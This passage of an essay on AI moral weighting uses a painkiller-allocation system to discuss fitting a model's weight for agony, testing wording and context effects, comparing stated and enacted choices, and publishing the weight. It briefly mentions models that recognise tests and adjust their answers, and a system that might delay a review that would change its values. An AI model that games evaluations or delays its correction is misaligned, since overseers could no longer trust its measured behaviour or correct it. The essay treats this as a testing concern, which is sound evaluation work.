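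A shift of that size would be enough to change who gets the painkillers. The hospital's five patients take priority over a hundred people with headaches if an hour of agony counts for more than 20 hours of headache. A model that puts the figure at 25 in one setting and about 10 in another, 2.47 times lower, would treat different people depending on whether it was writing a report or an email. This is only a rough guide, because Trhlik and colleagues calculated ratios of utilities, not of hours. They also found that asking with no task was not a neutral baseline, since it produced the second most unusual answers of the five settings. A bare A-or-B question tests a situation that a deployed model will rarely face.

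### Tests of how models treat animals

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested models for speciesism, discrimination based on species. They collected 1,003 remarks in which a speaker treats animals as a resource, such as praise for a durable pair of buffalo-hide boots, and asked 17 models whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. They classified remarks about fur as wrong more often (49%) than remarks about meat (28%), a pattern similar to Western custom. Newer models didn't reliably classify more remarks as wrong. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet did so for 30%, 19% and 21% of the remarks.

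A perfect score on this test means condemning every remark, so its makers have made a value choice. The percentages also don't measure how much weight a model gives an animal's pain relative to a person's. A model could object to the boots but give a buffalo's pain a thousandth of the weight of a person's, or accept the boots but give it half.

The researchers came closer to measuring a moral weight when they used dilemmas that psychologists had already put to people. In one set, two boats are sinking and the model can save only one. All seven models in this part of the study nearly always saved one person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and they favoured humans more strongly than adults or children had. A designer can't use these answers to set a weight for pain, because the dilemmas are about death, and a person who dies usually loses many more years of life than a dog does. The same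 answers to dilemmas about pain would imply an r below 0.01. To test that, she would need to ask, for example, whether the model would spare one person or ten pigs an hour with a broken leg.

In another set of questions, a human and a chimpanzee have the same fatal illness, and there is only enough medicine for one. When the question stated that they had equal mental abilities, all seven models were neutral, while people had favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five models chose the chimpanzee. These answers seem to fit Kagan's view that moral status rises with psychological abilities. But Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that mentioning mental ability may have led the models to use it, and that nobody has checked whether they would do the same with an obviously irrelevant trait.

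The models' writing was less even-handed. The researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models complied with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused about 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. Few people believe that dogs can suffer and pigs can't, so the models have probably learned a custom rather than a theory of welfare. A designer can check for this by changing only which species is injured. Jotautaitė and colleagues describe a study by Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) that examined the risk of animal harm in models' answers to invented questions and questions from Reddit.

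Newer results suggest that one such test isn't enough. A 2026 study by Trhlik and colleagues included outcomes such as saving 100 bees or 100 elephants. The rank that the model Qwen3-30B gave an animal outcome changed significantly in 58% of comparisons between tasks, so a measurement of its concern for bees in one kind of document may not hold in another.

### Trading points against pain

Earlier research tested how models respond to pain that a question attributes to them. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models to score points in a text game. In some versions the highest-scoring option carried a pain penalty, and in others a lower-scoring option carried a pleasure reward. The researchers varied the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure. In at least one version, models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet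 and GPT-4o mostly chose points until the intensity passed some level, then mostly switched to a lower-scoring option. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at every intensity but usually preferred points to pleasure.

This is no evidence that the models felt anything, but the design is still useful because the intensity at which a model switches reveals a trade-off it might not describe if asked. A version that also varied the points could be used to estimate k. If a model gave up 10 points to avoid a pain of intensity 2 and 40 points to avoid a pain of intensity 4, the pain would count as four times as bad when its intensity doubled, so k would be 2. This assumes that every point is worth the same to the model.

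Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) later used trade-offs to look for preferences too, according to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which extended the method from imagined outcomes to choices between real tasks. These experiments test what a model would choose for itself, but the painkiller system has to choose for other people. A model might give less weight to its own stipulated pain than to theirs.

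### Fitting k to a model's choices

A direct test of k can start by asking the model to choose between relieving one hour of pain at intensity 100 and relieving 1,000 hours at intensity 1. The model is told that the stronger pain feels a hundred times as intense, so that the scores form a ratio scale. If the model is indifferent, its implied k satisfies 100^k = 1,000, so k is log(1,000) / log(100), or 1.5, the same value at which the national system's two options tied.

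Nobody knows in advance where a model is indifferent, so the tester varies the hours of mild pain and asks each question many times. She might get these results, which are invented:

| Hours at intensity 1 | How often the model relieves the one hour at intensity 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

The model switches at 1,000 hours, which again gives 1.5. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) similarly argues that to recover a price from either-or choices, researchers have to vary the prices and fit a model of how the chooser decides.

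A fuller test varies intensity, the number of people and the hours per person separately, over a few hundred pairs. The tester then fits

ln(odds of relieving A) = c + a × ln(people) + b × ln(hours) + d × ln(intensity)

Each quantity in brackets is A's figure divided by B's. The constant c measures any tendency to choose the first option. If the model treats people and hours as interchangeable, as V does, then a equals b, and k is d / b. In the table, b is about 0.87 and d is about 1.3. If a and b differ, the model's choices depend on how hours of pain are divided among people, and no value of k will make V describe those choices correctly.

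The tester should report b and d as well as k, because k can be high either because d is high or because b is low. Suppose one model has a b of 1 and a d of 1.5, so its k is 1.5. Another has the same d but a b of only 0.3, so its k is 5. The two models are equally sensitive to agony, but the second is less sensitive to numbers and treats a million hours of headache much like a thousand. People make the same mistake, and a designer who wants k to express concern about agony shouldn't accept a k that is high because of insensitivity to numbers.

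k may also change with intensity, which a single value would hide. Suppose the model treats an hour at intensity 10 as equal to 10 hours at intensity 1, and an hour at intensity 100 as equal to 100 hours at intensity 10. Then k is 1 at the bottom of the scale and 2 at the top, and the figure of 1.5 is only an average. The argument from consent supports this pattern. The two answers also imply that an hour at 100 equals 1,000 hours at 1. If the model gives 50,000 instead, its answers don't fit any consistent scale, and the tester shouldn't report a k.

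Some models may never switch. If a model relieves the single hour of agony even when the alternative is 10^12 hours of mild pain, its k is above 6 or it has a lexical threshold. Testing with more hours of mild pain would raise that lower bound but never rule out a very high k. The tester can still search for a threshold by raising the intensity of one patient's pain a point at a time and watching for a jump in the weight the model gives it.

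A model given "intensity 100" and "1,000 hours" may treat the question as arithmetic and multiply the numbers, which would make it appear to have a k of 1. The tester should therefore repeat the test in ordinary words, such as by comparing an hour of kidney stones with many hours of headache. The answer then depends on both how intense the model takes kidney stones to be and how much extra weight it gives to intensity. Suppose the model judges one hour of kidney stones to be as bad as 1,000 hours of headache. If its k is 1.5, as found in the numerical test, it must take kidney stones to be 100 times as intense as a headache, compared with 1,000 times if its k is 1.

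### Checking wording, order and language

*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) recommends phrasing every moral question in many ways, because most evaluations use only one phrasing and so miss contradictory answers. For the painkiller test, combining five wordings, two orders, four languages and three working contexts would give 120 versions of each pair. The contexts should come from the system's real work, such as a stock report, a message to a hospital and a summary for a minister.

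In Khan and colleagues' tests of cultural values, models' answers also depended on whether a scale ran upwards or downwards and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These trivial changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. When the researchers had models rate job applications, asking for reasons first also had a large effect on some ratings. A tester should therefore let the model reason before answering if it will do so when deployed.

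The designer needs both the average and the range of k across all the versions. In the original painkiller case, the hospital comes first if k is above about 1.3. If k runs from 1.2 to 1.5 depending on the wording, the model's answer about who should get the shipment also changes with the wording, and an average of 1.35 doesn't show that.

Comparing pains of very different intensities makes the estimate of k vary less with context. If a change of context multiplies the hours at which the model is indifferent by 2.47, k rises by about 0.2 when one pain is a hundred times as intense as the other, but by about 0.4 when it is ten times as intense. The model itself is no more consistent, however, and its choices between kidney stones and headaches will still shift by the larger amount.

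The test should also allow neutral answers and distinguish "equally bad" from "it depends". *Mind the Gap* discarded both because its rankings needed clear winners. A test for k can use "equally bad" because it marks the point where the model's answer switches. "It depends" provides no data for fitting k, but if a model gives that answer often, the tester can ask what it depends on and add the missing detail to the question.

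### Comparing answers with actions

A model may recommend one thing and do another. To check for this, the tester can put it in charge of a simulated warehouse, with a stock list, a queue of orders and a tool for dispatching deliveries. The instructions don't mention ethics, and the orders describe patients in ordinary clinical language. After several hundred simulated days, the tester fits the same equation to the deliveries.

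Suppose we estimate k at 1.5 from the model's answers and 1.1 from its deliveries. When we ask about the five patients with kidney stones and the hundred people with headaches, the model recommends sending the shipment to the hospital. But when the same orders arrive in its queue, it sends the shipment to the pharmacies, so the k of 1.1 determines what happens to the patients.

The gap might have another cause, such as the model saving fuel, serving the oldest order first or favoring the pharmacist who wrote the most insistent email. The tester can vary distance, timing and tone at random and add each to the equation, so that they don't distort the estimate of k.

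*AI Revealed Preferences* warns against the common shortcut of treating answers to hypothetical cases as revealed preferences. An earlier study compared models' stated preferences with supposedly revealed ones, but it measured the latter with another hypothetical case, which the model had no reason to take for a real choice. Some evidence from Mazeika and colleagues has the same limit. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had given the highest utility just over 60% of the time. That shows some consistency between two kinds of answer, but both were about hypothetical choices.

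Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that the most recent reasoning models may recognise an evaluation and adjust their answers to look less biased. A model that detects that a warehouse is simulated might send everything to the patients in agony because it predicts that the tester wants this. The tester can run the same orders in several versions, from an obvious exercise to the most convincing copy of the real system she can build. If k falls as the realism rises, she has good reason to distrust the higher figures. If k stays the same, she learns less, because the model may have recognised every version as a test.

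Tests also can't reproduce the highest stakes. Asking a model about a billion people is as easy as asking about five, and the model may have no reason to treat the two questions differently. A system that actually controlled supplies for a billion people would also have options that the simulation left out, such as delaying a review that might change its k. An equation fitted to warehouse deliveries doesn't estimate how the system would use those options.

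The result also applies to only one version of the model. Trhlik and colleagues call their audit a snapshot that later training may make outdated. If the developer updates the model in April, a k measured in March describes a system no longer in use, so the designers have to run the test again. Between tests, they can fit the equation to the real dispatch records, which requires no pretence. This would reveal a change in k only after some patients had gone without painkillers, and only for the kinds of decision the system already makes.

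## Justifying the choice to the people it affects

Suppose the painkiller system sends its last shipment to the five hospital patients, and one of the hundred people with headaches asks why. The patients' agony scores 10 for intensity and her headache scores 1. If weight were proportional to intensity, an hour of agony would count as much as ten hours of headache. The designers squared the scores, so their system counts it as much as a hundred hours. She wants to know what entitles the designers to give agony ten times its proportional weight.

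A designer could justify the weight given to intense suffering in five ways to someone affected by the AI. The designer could say that the weight is correct, that it fits the judgements people hold after careful thought, that people with different moral views could all accept it, that it came from a fair procedure, or that it is the compromise the parties with power agreed on.

### Five answers to the woman with the headache

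A designer who says ten is the correct weight needs an argument for that figure, and philosophers' arguments rarely support it. The argument for proportional weight leads to a factor of 1. Arguments for extra weight tend to justify more than ten. Mogensen, for example, starts from plausible principles and concludes that there is suffering no amount of happiness can make up for. The argument from consent supports giving agony priority but doesn't specify how much. Even if ten were correct, someone who found the argument unconvincing would have only the designer's word for it.

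Considered judgements can at least produce a number. The philosopher John Rawls called the goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which more information, argument or time to think would no longer change someone's moral views. The designer can work towards it by asking herself whether she would leave one person with kidney stones untreated for an hour to spare 50 people an hour of headache, and whether she would do so to spare 200. If she refuses at 50, agrees at 200 and isn't sure in between, her judgements support a factor between 5 and 20. That range includes 10, but it also includes 7. The woman with the headache may have thought just as carefully as the designer and settled on 1.

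It may be easier to find a decision that people with different views could accept, because they don't have to agree on a factor of ten. The hospital gets this shipment whenever the factor is above 2. Someone who believes that agony really scores 90 can accept that result without any extra weight, and someone with a lexical threshold can accept it too. A person who accepts the score of 10 and insists on proportional weight still can't. Fewer people could accept the result as the number of headaches grows, because the factor has to be above 8 for 400 headaches and above 20 for 1,000.

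Rawls also proposed finding principles that everyone could accept by choosing them from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing one's own position. Behind the veil, the woman has a 5 in 105 chance of kidney stones and a 100 in 105 chance of a headache. If she cares only about her own expected pain, she sends the shipment to the hospital when an hour of agony would be more than 20 times as bad for her as an hour of headache. This turns the moral question into one about her own trade-offs, which is easier to ask. But on this reasoning, agony never gets more weight than the people choosing would give it in their own lives.

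Real people behind a veil don't seem to reason only in that way. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran five experiments in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group in a harvesting game. Participants who didn't know their position in the game were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off member. They also mentioned fairness more often and were more likely to stand by their choice once they learned their position. These results give some support to sending the shipment to the hospital, but little to a factor of ten, because the game involved no pain and participants weren't choosing a number.

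A designer who relies on a fair procedure must accept its result. If the district votes for a factor of 1, she can't keep a factor of 10 and still cite the vote. People who vote for their own relief will choose the pharmacies by 100 to 5. Somebody also has to decide who votes and on what question before anyone can vote. The political scientist Mahendra Prasad has called this the democratic imposition problem.

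Finally, suppose the health ministry wanted a factor of 1, a patients' group wanted 100, and they settled on 10. The deal may last, because both sides would lose from a fight. But people having a kidney stone attack can rarely take part in negotiations, and hens can't take part at all. The figure also depends on bargaining power, and might have been 3 if the patients' group had been weaker. The woman can be told that the system uses 10 because of this deal, but that gives her no reason to think 10 is the right factor.

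I think she has more reason to listen to the answer about what people with different views could accept than to the others, because it doesn't require her to adopt the designer's morality. But it depends on what people in fact accept.

### What people accept in surveys

The best evidence comes from Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*. They recruited 474 Americans online and asked some of them to imagine a world of extremely happy people, who feel as if they are falling in love, and extremely unhappy people, who feel as if someone is torturing them. On average, these participants said that 76% of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The other participants imagined that everyone had both experiences, and said on average that people would have to be happy 75% of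 the time. These results show no sign that people object more to trading one person's suffering for another's happiness than to the same trade within one life.

Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equal in intensity, and that an hour of each would cancel out for the person who felt them. Among those who judged a world of separate happy and unhappy people, the average fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Many people gave suffering almost no extra weight once they accepted that the intensities matched.

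For a designer who wants to know how weight should rise with intensity, the most relevant study is one that varied intensity. Its 356 participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), on which 1 was very mild. The last column of the table shows the answers I calculated for someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight and counts both in proportion to intensity, taking "mild" as 1 and "extreme" as 100.

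| Happiness and suffering in the imagined world | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person | Share required by equal, proportional weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 | 99% |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 | 1% |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 | 50% |

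When the happiness was mild, the number of happy people required rose from 1.8 for mild suffering to 4.5 for extreme suffering. The number became 2.5 times as large, although the suffering was a hundred times as intense. Taken literally, the answers give agony a fortieth of the weight proportional to its intensity, whereas the painkiller designers want to give it ten times its proportional weight.

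I doubt that many participants believe this. Percentages are a poor way to express large ratios, since someone who thinks a thousand happy people are needed for each one in agony has to write 99.9%. Averaging hides these ratios further, because a few answers near 100% barely move the mean. Participants also wanted 62% of people to be happy even when the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, where proportional weights require only 1%. Many were probably judging by head count, feeling that most people in a good world should be happy. The study is decent evidence that people weigh suffering somewhat more than happiness, but a designer can't use it to set an exponent.

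The extra weight people give to suffering also depends on the question they are asked. When Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million, participants thought an extremely happy person improved it about as much as an extremely unhappy person made it worse. In an earlier pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and when asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody gave a figure below 800. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. A sample of 14 is weak evidence, but the contrast matters for a system that acts, because people may tolerate a trade when they judge a world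 from outside and refuse to carry out the same trade themselves.

Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, applies the survey ratios to the real world. People across the world rate their lives at about 5.3 on average on a ladder from 0 to 10. If scores below 5 are suffering and count double, the balance turns negative, since that only requires low scores to pull the average down by more than 0.3 points. An AI that also counted suffering double and set the zero point at 5 would conclude that humanity's present existence is worse than nothing. That conclusion would rest heavily on a ratio that people gave for imaginary worlds. The philosopher William MacAskill also disputes the zero point, arguing that a score below 5 doesn't mean that suffering dominates a life. Contestabile replies that people with such scores usually report stress and dissatisfaction, and he calls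 his result provisional.

AI companies have begun to ask the public about their models' principles. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive requests. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the participants' responses suggested and rejected others.

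The 80% agreement doesn't help with the painkiller choice because, as OpenAI acknowledges, participants judged differences in behaviour in isolation, whereas setting a weight for agony requires weighing one principle against another. OpenAI also chose the requests, required participants to read English and didn't check its final proposals with them. The model that did the ranking had learned from human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. To find out how the public weighs agony, a company would have to ask people to choose between two shipments and vary the numbers, as a tester would with a model.

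### Shaping the views that shape the AI

If a system bases the weight it gives intense suffering on people's views, anyone who wants a different weight has a reason to change those views or to change whose views count. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a follow-up to his work on social choice, Baum (2024) calls any such act a manipulation, whether the motives are good or bad. Some manipulations happen while designers are building the system, and others happen once it is in use.

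The surveys suggest that a designer could get the weight she wanted by choosing the question. For a low weight on suffering, she could ask about mild feelings of equal intensity and get 1.6 to 1. For a higher weight, she could ask about torture and get 3 to 1, or ask people to press a button and get a refusal on any terms. She could also choose whom to ask. In the torture question, women required 78% happiness (3.6 to 1) and men 72% (2.6 to 1), though the gap was smaller and not statistically significant in the two later studies. The designer could then present the result as society's view, which Baum compares to the sham elections that authoritarian rulers hold to look legitimate.

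Outsiders can do it too. A company that sells headache tablets could pay for advertisements claiming that kidney stones hurt less than people think. Baum also imagines two countries, one of which builds a very powerful AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. The other, which has spent its money on weapons, kills the first country's people, and the AI then follows the values of those who remain. He thinks a milder version of this has already happened. Indigenous peoples tend to value animals and future generations more than other populations do, so an AI that surveys people alive today will give animals less weight than it would have if colonisers had not killed so many Indigenous people.

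Some manipulations are good. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed whose values counted. A film in which patients describe their kidney stone attacks would shift a vote on the weight of agony just as the advertisements would, yet most people would welcome the film. A designer needs some way to tell good manipulations from bad ones, and Baum offers three tests. A manipulation may be good because society approves of it through its existing procedures, because it improves the rules for whose views count and how the system measures and combines them, or because it is good according to some other ethical theory.

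The designers can condemn the massacre everywhere only by using an ethical theory from outside the procedure. The rules about who counts are not enough, because if only living people have a say, the dead have no votes to suppress. Existing law forbids killing in most places, but in a dictatorship the law may not come from any collective choice. The designers also cannot rely on the procedure's output, because that is what the manipulator is trying to change.

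A society can judge today's advertisements by rules it adopted before anyone ran them, such as a ban on false medical claims. That works well in practice, and designers should rely on it. But somebody shaped the views behind those earlier rules too, so I think Baum is right that we still need an outside standard. It can be a simple one. "Don't kill voters and don't deceive them about pain" would rule out both the massacre and the advertisements, and people with very different views on k could accept it.

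CEV would probably correct for the advertisements, since people who knew more would see through them, but it couldn't consult the dead. Baum suggests a hybrid, in which an AI mainly maximises experienced welfare and follows society's views where this reduces welfare only slightly. The painkiller designers could do something similar by letting the public choose any factor between 1 and 30, which would limit the damage a dishonest campaign could do. The designers would have to justify both limits themselves, and they could abuse the power to set them, as the designers of any framework could.

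### Whose values are the danger?

Two publications from 2026 disagree about which values people should fear in a powerful AI. In July, Leighton and Veldran (2026) argued in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that matching AI to society's present values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment" because society tolerates a great deal of intense suffering. An AI that faithfully adopted those values could expand factory farming, spread wild animal suffering, create digital minds that suffer as a by-product, and entrench society's neglect of suffering. They treat this danger as separate from human misuse of AI and from AI that escapes control with the wrong goals.

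The painkiller system could fail in the way they describe. In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, Leighton points to dying patients who can't get morphine. If a health service that had left such patients without morphine trained the system on its past deliveries, the system would learn to leave patients in pain, and fewer doctors would be in a position to object.

Leighton and Veldran want policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. They list risk scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, provides some evidence of neglect. It reports that AI governance documents systematically leave out animals' interests. When these documents do mention animals, they usually describe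 them as resources or parts of an ecosystem.

The group has also published *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, which proposes a field of research on how laws and institutions for AI could reduce suffering most effectively. Researchers would check, for instance, whether a rule designed for national security also reduces suffering, and work out how to change it if it doesn't. The proposal appeals to the fact that nearly every plausible moral theory treats suffering as deeply important. That may be enough to justify the research, but it doesn't justify a factor of ten, because the theories disagree about the specific number.

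In September, *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gave the opposite warning. It says that total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of wellbeing regardless of who has it, would favour giving everything to super-beneficiaries, even if that meant human extinction. It cites Shulman and Bostrom's compromise as a sign of utilitarians' priorities. It also claims that such views are common inside AI companies and rare outside them, and calls their influence an insider threat.

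The commentary's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate, not a survey result. The commentary also lists personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and the founders of effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible. These ties don't show what anyone would do, and the commentary concedes that possibly none of the people it names would endorse extinction. Its better argument is that even someone who didn't endorse extinction might accept a risk of it that the public would refuse, if they cared enough about the happiness of future AIs.

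The claim that the public rejects this morality is partly right. The average survey participant gave suffering more weight than a total utilitarian does, but participants roughly agreed with classical utilitarians about adding a happy or an unhappy person. They were judging which world was better, and few of them would have agreed to kill anyone to bring that world about.

The AI Frontiers commentary that gave the warning also makes two proposals. The first is that the US government should step in to block utilitarian influence at AI companies as AI research becomes more automated and depends less on individual employees. The second is that AI should follow common-sense morality in the meantime, and for this the commentary recommends Eigenism, the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. Eigenism is better guidance for a parent than for a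 health service. The painkiller system has no family of its own, and if it instead added up how much everyone else cared about each patient, a widow with no relatives would wait behind a man with many. Eigenism also doesn't settle how much worse agony is than a headache. Screening out a moral view such as utilitarianism would also be a manipulation in Baum's sense, and its defenders would need to explain why it was a good one.

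Neither publication discusses the other, but each raises an awkward question about the other's position. One is what would protect a hen from an AI that follows common-sense morality, which allows factory farming. The other is who authorised anyone to build in compassionate values if they differ from what most people now believe. The publications are closer on extinction than their titles suggest. Leighton and Veldran count the "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life among the risks, and both publications favour keeping humans in control of AI.

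I think Leighton and Veldran are right about the charge of neglect, since a view can be unpopular and correct, as opposition to slavery once was. But being right wouldn't entitle them, or a company that agreed with them, to impose a factor of ten in secret. The commentary's objection to small groups deciding for everyone applies to suffering-focused designers as much as to utilitarians. They can answer it only if outsiders can see and contest the choice.

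### What a designer should publish

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a public reference point for understanding and criticising the company's approach. A designer who gives agony extra weight could publish a similar document about the single number that sets that weight. For the painkiller system, the core of the document would fit on a page.

| What to publish | What the painkiller designers might write |
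|---|---|
| The weight | One hour of kidney stones counts as 100 hours of mild headache. That is ten times the ratio of their intensity scores, which are 10 and 1. |
| The reasons | People in agony often can't accept it in return for anything. We chose ten by judging cases, and no survey or argument gave us that figure. |
| The alternatives rejected | Proportional weight, because it would leave one person in agony to spare eleven people a headache. A lexical threshold, because it would ignore any number of headaches. |
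| The effect of an error | If the factor should be 5, our choice is wrong when there are between 50 and 100 headaches for each patient in agony. If it should be 20, our choice is wrong when there are between 100 and 200. |
| Who can revise it | A board that includes patients, after a public notice and a delay. Anyone may propose a change. |

The designers should publish the scale along with the weight, because squaring has a different effect on a scale that has already been stretched to reflect the trades people make. They should also publish the weight that their tests infer from actual deliveries. If the published weight is 100 hours but the deliveries imply 15, the woman with the headache should be judging the 15-hour figure.

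The designers should separate evidence from judgement when they give their reasons. The survey figure of three to one doesn't support giving agony extra weight, because participants compared suffering with happiness, not headaches with kidney stones. If the designers say openly that they chose the figure of ten themselves, critics can challenge that choice, and the designers won't be passing off a sham consultation as a public mandate.

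The effect of an error is probably the most useful entry, and the one that designers are most likely to leave out. Suppose that a factor of 5 and a factor of 20 give different answers for only 30 of last year's 1,000 shipments. People who disagree about the factor could then argue about only those 30. If the number were 600, the designers would have much less justification for settling the factor among themselves. They should also report the effect of an error in the moral weights of animals, where a plausible error can change nearly every decision.

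Publishing the weight gives patients a reason to exaggerate their pain and shows a company that sells headache tablets which number to challenge. The designers can keep some of the checks on reported pain confidential while publishing what the system does with the results, but if they keep the weight itself secret, they can't claim that people had a chance to object to it.

The last entry should list who can change the weight, what would persuade them to, and how long a change takes. It should also list who can't change it, such as the system itself or a minister acting alone. After reading the page, the woman with the headache may still think ten is too high, but she would know which board to write to and that a better case for three could change where next year's shipments go.
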